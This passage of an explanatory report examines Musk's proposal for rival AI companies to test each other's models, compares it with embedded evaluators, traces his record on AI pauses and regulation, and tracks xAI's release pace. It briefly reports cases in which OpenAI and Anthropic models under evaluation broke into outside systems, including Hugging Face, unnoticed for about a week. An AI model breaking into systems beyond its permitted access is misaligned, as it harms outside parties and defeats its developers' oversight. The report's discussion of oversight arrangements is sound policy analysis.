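The American nuclear industry is a closer parallel. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded an institute whose inspection teams include staff from other operators. But those operators mostly served separate regions and had little to gain from one another's delays, and a federal regulator already had the power to shut down their plants. Musk's plan would have direct competitors review each other's work, with a regulator to follow later, if at all.

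### Theft, delay and competition law

One of the summit's hosts asked whether companies would use the tests to take information from each other. Musk replied that everything done with a testing tool is logged, so attempts to steal intellectual property or distil a model should be easy to spot. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which can copy some of its abilities for less money than developing them independently.

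In the spring of 2026, Musk testified in an Oakland courtroom that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to Awesome Agents Weekly's *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*. The newsletter notes that American companies had spent months condemning Chinese firms for the same practice. OpenAI logs the use of its API, but this did not prevent the distillation. The companies Musk wants to recruit could reasonably ask why they should give him, or the Chinese developers they have been accusing, early access to their models.

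Still, his answer is better than that history suggests. It is hard to spot one company distilling a model among millions of paying customers, particularly if it uses several accounts. A rival testing under its own name, through one account with a request limit, would be far easier to watch. The loss would also usually be small, because the rival could buy access to the same model a fortnight later. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations, so at least one company has found that it can separate the two uses in practice.

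Logs would not stop testers from learning about a rival's plans and products simply by using its model. After a week with an unreleased model, a company would know how strong it is, what it does well and when it is coming out, and could adjust its own launch or prices. The risk grows if testers see the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. It is greatest for a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first refused to release publicly because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Giving eight competitors in two countries access to such a model would amount to a limited release.

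Rivals also have an interest in delaying each other. A company about to launch its own product would gain from a public statement that a competitor's was unsafe, and such a statement is the sanction Musk proposes. His personal history adds to this concern, since he has fought OpenAI in court and regularly attacks Sam Altman online. Asked about this in July, he said he and Altman would talk if they had to and would "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world".

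The plan has some built-in protection against false alarms besides rivals' goodwill, which is a weak safeguard. Musk gives no rival a veto, so a false alarm would embarrass the developer and perhaps take up some days of work, but the developer could still release the model. A good test can also be repeated. If xAI claimed that an OpenAI model had given usable instructions for a weapon, OpenAI could run the same questions and show the results to a third party. A company that raised false alarms would also soon face them in return.

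Companies that expect to test each other many times a year also have reason to go easy on each other, in the hope of the same treatment. This seems a more serious danger than false alarms, which are public and can be checked, because nobody outside would know about a warning that a rival withheld. Publishing every tester's results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, would make it harder to withhold one.

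As far as the reports show, Musk did not answer the objection from competition law in either interview. Mutual testing raises a milder antitrust problem than Amodei's second step, because it doesn't limit how much or how fast anyone builds. But competitors would share details of unreleased products, and all would agree to wait a week or two before selling them. If several of them then jointly declared another company's model unsafe, that company could call it a boycott. Musk's regular calls among the companies would worry an antitrust lawyer just as much.

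The plan could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats, although they do not share unreleased models there. The plan would probably need written rules about what testers may share with colleagues in product development, and perhaps assurance from the government that it would not prosecute. If so, it would take longer to start than Musk suggested.

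### Dangers that arise before release

The plan's largest gap is that a model could cause harm before rivals get to test it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still inside the company, undergoing an evaluation, so no rival would have had access to them yet. Musk recorded the Economist interview on 20 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so he had not designed his plan with that kind of event in mind. He repeated the plan in September without any reported change to when testing would begin.

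Axios reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed a case in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. At both companies the harm came from testing, which is a difficulty for Musk's plan because it calls for more testing by more people. A test of a model's hacking skills can go wrong if the test environment has a security flaw, and eight companies would have eight environments to secure.

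Companies also use their models internally before they sell them. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who noted that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. In that time a model may write code for its successor and work with the company's own systems. Two weeks of outside testing afterwards would reveal little about what the model had done inside the company.

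The calls every few weeks in Musk's plan were meant for "any safety and security issues", so a company could use them to tell the others about an incident during training, and the others could check their own systems for the same problem. But a company can only report an incident it has noticed, and according to Musk, OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents were doing.

### Mutual testing and embedded evaluators

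Amodei's embedded evaluators would be better placed to catch such events, though they would bring fewer kinds of expertise.

| | Mutual testing (Musk) | Embedded evaluators (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Rival developers, American and Chinese | Independent outside organisations, such as METR |
| When | For a week or two before release | Continuously, including during training |
| With what access | The model's responses through an API | Access like an employee's to staff, systems and records |
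| Who can stop a release | The developer; rivals can only warn the public, and the government can step in as a last resort | The developer; evaluators can publish what they find, unless a law gives someone more power |

Neither arrangement gives the testers a veto. They differ mainly in what the testers can see. A rival sees how a finished model answers, while an embedded evaluator can also see how the company trained it, what the model did in internal use and whether staff ignored a warning. But a company picks and contracts with its evaluators, whereas under Musk's plan it could not exclude the competitor most eager to find fault. A company could easily do both, and the two would catch different failures.

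Musk's plan would delay the release of models without slowing their training. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and begins training the next one on 2 March. Its rivals test the finished model until 14 March, and the company releases it on 15 March. The next model still finishes training on the same date as it would have without the test. If testing delays every release by two weeks, the interval between releases stays the same, and the company's best internal model is as strong as it would have been.

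Mutual testing might not delay a release at all, because rivals could work during the weeks that companies already spend on their own safety tests between finishing a model and selling it. A company could follow Musk's plan and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed, unless rivals found something so serious that the company moved staff or computing power away from its next model to deal with it. Altman, by contrast, wrote that pacing has real downsides and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News.

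### What xAI itself has accepted

Musk's company xAI has accepted some outside testing, though its safety record is weaker than those of the companies he would like it to examine. In the spring of 2026, xAI signed a voluntary agreement that lets the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported. A few months after xAI signed, Musk told The Economist that officials would find it hard to judge a model.

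xAI was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum as of July 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez checked. Since the forum is the nearest thing the industry has to the regular safety calls that Musk recommends, joining it would have been an easy first step.

xAI does have a written safety policy, a risk management framework published in August 2025. It says that before release, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. The model should also lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models state things they have reason to believe false. The second limit is very lenient. Both limits depend on xAI's own measurements, and anyone can train a model to do well on a public test, so the framework is open to the two criticisms that Musk made of the industry at the summit.

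The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter that Musk signed, gave xAI an overall D in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. The grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor practice, but xAI could have improved its grade simply by disclosing more.

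In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the launch. This was a small test of the sanction in Musk's plan, since competitors raised the alarm about his own product. Their criticism may have led xAI to publish the report sooner, but the model was on sale the whole time.

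Rivals could have tested Grok's underlying model for two weeks before its release and still missed the chatbot's most notorious failures, because both came from changes made after it was public. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated topics, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on an update that had made it imitate extremist posts on X.

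The third failure came around the turn of 2026, when users of X got Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, before xAI restricted the feature in mid-January. The European Commission opened another investigation later that month. Any competitor that tried the image editor for an afternoon would probably have found the problem without a subtle test, provided that xAI had treated the new feature as a release and submitted it for review.

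Musk could have started the scheme with Grok without waiting for other companies, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators. xAI could have given OpenAI, Anthropic and Google access to its next model two weeks early and invited them to publish what they found. There is no sign that it has done so.

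## What limits on AI had Musk supported before September 2026?

Musk has supported one pause in AI development, the six-month halt called for in the 2023 open letter he signed. He has asked for regulation far more often, starting in 2014, and in August 2024 he endorsed a California bill that would have applied to his own company. He has also given many warnings about AI without proposing a remedy. Such warnings and calls for regulation don't necessarily imply support for a slowdown, because a person can think AI is dangerous without wanting to slow it down, and a regulator can inspect companies' models without delaying their work.

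Musk's view of a pause changed more than his views on other limits. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could. By July 2026 he was saying that even if there were a stop button, perhaps nobody should press it.

### Warnings and appeals for regulation, 2014 to 2018

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Two months later, in a talk at MIT, he said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", a line journalists have repeated ever since, including when he launched xAI (Pastis, 2023). In the same talk he said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level.

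In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had recently set up. The money paid for research on keeping AI safe and did not limit anyone's development of AI. That December he founded OpenAI with Altman and others as a non-profit laboratory, and he was its biggest initial donor. Emails disclosed in his later lawsuit show that Altman told him in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The idea that nobody can stop AI was therefore part of OpenAI's origins, eleven years before Musk repeated it to The Economist.

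Musk supported a ban on one use of AI, offensive weapons that choose their targets without meaningful human control. He signed an open letter against them in July 2015, and in August 2017 he and more than a hundred other founders of robotics and AI companies raised the same concern in a letter to the United Nations. Neither letter proposed limiting how capable AI models could become.

His appeal to the US governors in July 2017 came closer to that. At their summer meeting in Rhode Island, he called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and said governments should for once regulate before a disaster instead of after it. He wanted a new agency that would first learn what companies were doing and then write rules. When Arizona governor Doug Ducey objected to regulating something before anyone understood it, Musk answered that the agency's first job would be to learn about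 it.

He also told the governors that competing companies could not slow down on their own, because their shareholders would ask why a rival was developing AI faster. He said a regulator should therefore make them all wait until it was convinced they could proceed safely. This is much closer to what Amodei proposed in 2026 than anything Musk said that year. Musk was still on OpenAI's board when he spoke to the governors, so the rules he wanted would have applied to a laboratory he helped run.

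In September 2018, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic. He had left OpenAI's board that February.

### The 2023 open letter

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. News outlets reported it a week later, and several headlines named Musk, including TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023).

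The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that AI laboratories are in an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. It asks whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter agrees and adds, "That point is now."

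The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Anyone who signed the letter therefore endorsed a compulsory halt as the fallback.

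Work on existing models could continue. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the protocols. Governments were to speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and funding for safety research. The signatories named four precedents for stopping a dangerous technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

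More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The pause would mainly have affected OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but their chief executives did not sign. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to be debating different approaches to safety.

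The signatories did not say how to measure a system's power or how anyone would verify that a company had stopped. Two days after the news broke, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the threshold as models "larger than GPT-4", but a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival could not have known for certain whether its next model was larger.

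### Criticisms and replies

Many critics thought a pause was impractical. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called it "a terrible idea", Kahn reported, and said it could not realistically be carried out unless governments enforced it. He thought that would be worse, because governments would be stopping a technology they did not understand. The letter's fallback, government enforcement, addresses his concern about practicality but is the option he considered worse.

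Others pointed to competition. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, said that if the research did not happen in America it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a collective action problem, in which each company would lose by stopping alone even if all would gain by stopping together. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the request "not plausibly implementable". All three remarks appear in Mollman (2023), *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. The signatories had tried to address the problem of competition by asking for a pause that included every key actor, but they offered no way of bringing China in.

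The institute had a better reply to people who feared for the whole field. In its answers to questions, it stressed that the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect systems already on the market, and that it would apply to a very small pool of developers. Most of Ng's examples of useful AI in education, health care and food could have gone ahead with models no stronger than GPT-4.

Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that the harms had never come from AI being too powerful. She was worried about the concentration of power, damage to the information ecosystem and the energy that large models use. The letter's first footnote cites a paper she co-wrote, and some critics complained that the signatories had misrepresented it. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University suspected that the letter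 would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain, by advertising how powerful their products were. These objections concern priorities more than the pause itself, since someone could accept all of Bender's concerns and still want a temporary pause in training larger models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. He called instead for an indefinite worldwide halt.

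### The six months that followed

No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he said lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May, Google announced that it was already training Gemini. When it released the model in December, it reported better results than GPT-4's on most of the tests it used. So during the proposed pause, at least one company was apparently training the kind of system the signatories wanted to stop.

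Politicians and companies did pay much more attention to safety in those months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models' security tested before release, partly by outsiders. Britain began organising an international summit on AI safety for November. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had themselves alarmed many people. Tegmark, whose institute had published the letter, said in September that its impact had exceeded his expectations, and that company leaders who privately wanted to pause felt trapped in a race with each other.

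Musk also asked for regulation during these months. In June he told a technology conference in Paris that advanced AI was a "risk to the public" and needed strong rules, according to Mollman. After a closed meeting with US senators in September, he said that AI, like a sport, needed a referee. At the British summit in November, he described the referee as an independent third party that could observe the leading companies and sound the alarm if it had concerns. There is no sign that he campaigned for the government moratorium he had endorsed in March.

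Musk's timetable for regulation was also hard to reconcile with slowing AI. In July 2023, on the day he launched xAI, he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving to oversight in consultation with the industry, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. In the same conversation, he predicted that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive in five or six years. On those estimates, oversight would have begun not long before superintelligence arrived.

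### The founding of xAI

Musk was already setting up an AI company when he signed.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The Information, a technology news site, reports that Musk is recruiting researchers for a rival to ChatGPT |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The open letter's official date |
| 29 March | Newspapers report Musk's signature |
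| April | Business Insider reports that Musk has bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI publicly |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the letter's date |
| 4 November | xAI announces its first Grok model |

The incorporation date comes from the state filing, which lists Musk as the sole director and Jared Birchall as secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The public learned of the incorporation only on 14 April. *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023), an AFP report published by ABS-CBN, noted that it came before Musk's signature. Some later accounts reverse the order. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on his 2026 lawsuit, places the signature shortly before the incorporation, but the filing is better evidence.

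Incorporating a company is weak evidence of a plan, since people often register companies they never use. The GPUs, chips suited to the calculations used to train AI, are better evidence that Musk was serious. *Elon Musk reportedly purchases thousands of GPUs for generative AI project* (2023) notes that 10,000 GPUs could be a significant commitment to building a model. The reports do not establish whether he bought them before or after he signed. The GPUs were for Twitter, then a separate company, which planned to house them in one of its two remaining data centres, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*. But Twitter was hiring AI engineers at the same time, and Igor Babuschkin, a former DeepMind researcher whom The Information had named in February, became one of xAI's founders.

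In April, five weeks after registering X.AI, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he was going to start something called TruthGPT. He did not mention the registration. He launched the company on 12 July, just under four months after the date on the letter, with a team that included people from DeepMind and Microsoft and the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

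xAI did nothing in 2023 that the letter, read literally, would have forbidden, though that does not settle whether Musk was being candid. Pixel Envy's *Grok This*, a blog post about the first Grok model, makes the pedantic case that xAI did not break the pause, because seven months had passed and Grok was weaker than GPT-4. The argument about time is weak, because the signatories wanted to stop training, not product launches. xAI said in early November that Grok had had two months of training, which would put the start at about the beginning of September, inside the six months. The argument about Grok's capability is sound, since *Meet Grok* (Pringle, 2023) reports that xAI itself conceded that the model fell short of GPT-4, which was trained with far more data and computing power.

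The letter also looked convenient for Musk because a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held back the companies ahead of his new company, X.AI, but would not have affected X.AI itself for many months. He did not mention X.AI when he signed, and readers who knew of it might have judged his signature differently. But he could have signed to help X.AI only if he thought the pause might happen, and within three months he was saying he had never thought so.

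### Whether Musk expected the letter to work

At the Paris conference on 16 June 2023, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and that he had wanted to say for the record that there should be one. In November, a user on X asked him about the apparent hypocrisy of launching Grok. According to Pringle, he replied that he had signed "knowing it was futile".

These remarks are consistent with each other and with his complaint to Rogan in 2018 that trying to slow AI down had been futile. They are also convenient for him, because he has less to explain about ignoring the letter if he never expected it to work. The best evidence that he was sincere comes from July 2023, when he was launching a competing AI company and had good reason to drop the subject. Asked about his plans, he said he would pause advanced AI or digital superintelligence if he could, but "It doesn't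 seem like that is realistic."

By 2026 he was giving the letter less weight. When OpenAI's lawyers asked him about it in a deposition made public in February, he attacked OpenAI's safety record and claimed that xAI put safety first, according to Powered by AI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying ‘nobody committed suicide because of Grok’* (2026). At the trial in April, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, asked why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures. That is true, but it doesn't explain why he didn't disclose his plans. In 2023 he had described his signature as a statement of principle for the record, and such a statement is more convincing when the signer discloses his own interest.

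### California's SB 1047

Musk gave his clearest support for a binding limit on 26 August 2024, when he posted on X that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", though he described this as "a tough call" that would upset some people. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and compared it to regulating any other product that might endanger the public.

State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that no company was known to have reached by then. It would also have covered some expensive modifications of such models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether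 the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

From 2026, the bill would also have required developers to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

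The bill would not have paused AI development or required a licence or an official's permission to train or release a model. A company that took reasonable care could have gone as fast as it liked. The part of Amodei's later plan most like the bill is the demand for outside scrutiny, not the limit on speed. But the bill's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model would have been law, so the bill was stronger than either the voluntary accord that Musk signed at the White House in 2026 or his own scheme of mutual testing.

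Musk's position was unusual for the head of an AI company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after winning some amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. xAI was also building very large models, and Grok 3, which it released the following February, was probably big enough for the bill to cover. That makes it harder to explain Musk's support as a wish to see his larger competitors regulated. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, led the organisation whose political arm had sponsored the bill. This connection may explain how Musk came to consider the bill, but it doesn't mean his support was insincere.

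The legislature passed the bill that week. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, and said a smaller model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes a much stronger demand than the institute's 2023 letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed. Bengio and Wozniak, who both signed the 2023 letter, were among the first. Hinton also signed,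 though he had thought the earlier pause made no sense.

Musk was not among the signatories the institute announced, and there is no report that he signed later. He knew of the institute, having helped to fund it and signed its previous letter, in 2023. His absence is only moderate evidence of his opinion, because people leave statements unsigned for many reasons and he does not seem to have given his. A supporter of that letter could reasonably have refused to sign the statement. The letter asked for a halt of at least six months at a known level of capability, which a company could plan around, whereas the statement has no end date and its conditions might take decades to meet or never be met.

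His other remarks that year suggest that he would not have wanted to sign. In June 2025 he told young founders in San Francisco that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A few weeks later, presenting a new version of Grok, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it were not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He had said much the same about an AI apocalypse in June 2023, when he was still describing a pause as desirable.

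Musk had not given up on regulation altogether. In July 2025 his company xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. xAI complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

### Testimony in the OpenAI case

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and others of betraying the promise to run the company as a charity, came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk was the first witness. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that, under questioning from his own lawyer, he testified that he had warned President Obama about AI in 2015 and had talked about its safety to "anyone and everyone". He argued that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it.

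This principle restricts who may build AI, but not how fast they may build it. It would also exclude his own company, so if he still held it in 2026, he was not applying it to himself. He acknowledged on the stand that xAI is a for-profit business, and Piedmont Exedra reported that he had also tried to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025 with several commercial investors.

Through hours of cross-examination, Savitt suggested that Musk's fears about AI grew whenever someone else was in charge, though he did not dispute that AI was dangerous. He also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety. The record only partly supports Savitt. Musk's alarm about OpenAI grew after he left it, and he signed the 2023 letter when his own company had no model to pause. But he asked for a regulator in 2017 while he sat on OpenAI's board, and in 2024 he supported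 a bill that would have regulated xAI.

Musk sounded more hopeful when Savitt read him one of his posts about an amazing future with AI and robots. He replied that some possible futures were good and some were not, and that it was "generally better to err on the side of optimism than pessimism", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

At the trial, which Musk lost, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides that the case was not about the safety risks of AI. She would not let Musk's expert, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had also signed the 2023 letter, tell the jury about catastrophe or extinction. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that the risk was real, she said it was "ironic that your client is developing the same technology". *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a similar remark she made that morning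 and also reports her comment that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

### The stop button

Three months after he testified, Musk told The Economist that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, he said he sometimes thought that "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because he considered abundance for everyone the most likely result. He agreed when Beddoes suggested that he now regarded AI as inevitable and was hoping for the best. He said his philosophy was to enjoy the ride, and that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't".

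Much of the coverage focused on inevitability. Il Foglio (2026), for instance, reported Musk's agreement with Beddoes's summary. He had held that part of his view in some form since at least 2018, but his remark about the button contradicts his position of July 2023, when he wanted a pause but thought it unrealistic. He hedged the remark with "at times", "perhaps" and "probably". It shows that seven weeks before Amodei's essay he was no longer sure he would choose a pause even if one were possible, but not that he had come to oppose any pause.

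Musk was still not confident that AI was safe. Beddoes reminded him that he used to put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. According to the summary published with *Elon Musk on AI*, he stands by that figure, but in the conversation itself he said only that the risk was "not zero". When asked again about the number, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He also said he thought humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees beside a far more intelligent species. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he describes moving from "exhilaration to terror" in one day.

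The magazine's journalists remarked that his decision to look on the bright side conveniently serves his interests. It does, since he owns a large share of a company that builds AI and another that builds robots. He also admitted that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from it and taken the lead, and that he had so accelerated AI without meaning to. He concluded that one could be sad about this or "join the club".

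He did propose mutual testing of frontier models in the same interview. But he opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, which some officials in the Trump administration favoured. He thought a ban would do little to stop Chinese developers from winning the race.

### What stayed constant and what changed

Since 2014 Musk has consistently said that AI could destroy civilisation and that someone other than the developer should monitor it. His plan for rival companies to test each other also builds on his earlier statements. On the day he launched xAI in 2023, he recommended an industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs American film ratings. He made the same comparison at the All-In Summit three years later.

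Musk changed his mind about who should oversee AI and how much power they should have. In 2017 he described to the governors a regulator that could have made every company wait. The referee he wanted in 2023 would only observe and raise the alarm, while SB 1047 would have let a state official take a developer to court. In 2026 he proposed that competitors do most of the oversight and that the government step in only in emergencies, arguing that officials could not judge a frontier model. He did not explain why they could have done so in 2017, when by his own account they knew even less. One possible reason is that the models had become much harder to judge. Another is that he now owned a company the officials would be judging.

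Musk's support for slowing down faded earlier and more completely than his support for oversight. He is not known to have asked any company to train its models more slowly between the end of 2023 and September 2026. Reporters who read "Dario is right" as a call for a slowdown could point to the 2023 letter, but by July 2023 Musk had begun to doubt that a slowdown was a good idea, and within the year he had called it futile.

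## How fast is xAI developing its models, and did it slow down after September 2026?

Musk's company xAI was releasing new models faster in the summer of 2026 than ever before, and there is no sign that it deliberately slowed down after he posted "Dario is right" on 12 September. Nine days after the post, it released Grok 4.7, its most capable model up to then. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days that autumn, and Anthropic postponed its next big training run in November, but xAI announced no pause or delay. It could have delayed a model without outsiders knowing, because AI companies do not publish their internal schedules.

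Outsiders can judge how fast xAI is developing its models by how often it releases a major model, how fast its computing power grows, and how close Grok comes to the best models on independent tests. Each of these measures can mislead. Frequent releases may each contain only small improvements. A company may rent out the chips it buys. And Grok could catch up without improving any faster if its rivals slowed down.

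### Grok's releases

The table lists xAI's main language models since 2023 and leaves out smaller updates and models for speech, images and video.

| Model | Release | Time since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4 November 2023 | |
| Grok-1.5 | 28 March 2024 | Nearly 5 months |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 4½ months |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 6 months |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
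| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 4 months |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 (test version) | 3 months |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Nearly 5 months |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Nearly 6 weeks |
| Grok 5 | No known release by 5 December 2026 | |

Going by whole version numbers, xAI has slowed down a great deal. Grok-2 came nine months after Grok-1, Grok 3 came six months after that, and Musk unveiled Grok 4 less than five months later. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) covered the launch as part of an accelerating race with OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost seventeen months after the launch, there was still no Grok 5. But if point releases count too, xAI sped up, from one main model every few months to three in eleven weeks.

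Grok 4.7 was a bigger step than its number suggests. Version numbers are a marketing decision, and another company might well have called this model Grok 5. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, notes that companies often build several releases on one base model, the product of the first phase of training, whereas xAI built a new one for Grok 4.7. In reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, xAI also gave Grok 4.7 harder tasks than its predecessor and let it work on them for longer.

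The model that xAI calls Grok 5 is very late. R&D World reported that the company had planned to launch it at the end of 2025, and that it was then rumoured for the first quarter of 2026. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a blog post from a company that resells access to AI models, reports that xAI confirmed in January that Grok 5 was in training, and that Musk told investors in August that he planned to release it before the end of the year. Musk has spoken of about six trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for Grok 5, roughly three times the figure he gave for Grok 4.7. These delays all began before Amodei published his essay, so they cannot have been a response to it.

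Release dates also don't show most of the models a company is training. Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* reported an April 2026 post in which Musk said one of xAI's data centres was training seven models at once, including an image generator and a language model with ten trillion parameters. Customers would not have noticed if the company had stopped training one of them for safety reasons.

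### Colossus and Colossus 2

xAI trains Grok in and around Memphis, Tennessee, at a data centre called Colossus and a larger successor, Colossus 2. The first opened over the Labor Day weekend in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than any other single AI cluster had at the time, according to Fortune (2024). Musk said that building it had taken 122 days from start to finish. The company then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, according to Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage*, a note from an investment research firm. In July 2025 Musk posted that 230,000 chips at Colossus were training Grok, and that the first of 550,000 newer ones would start up at Colossus 2 within weeks.

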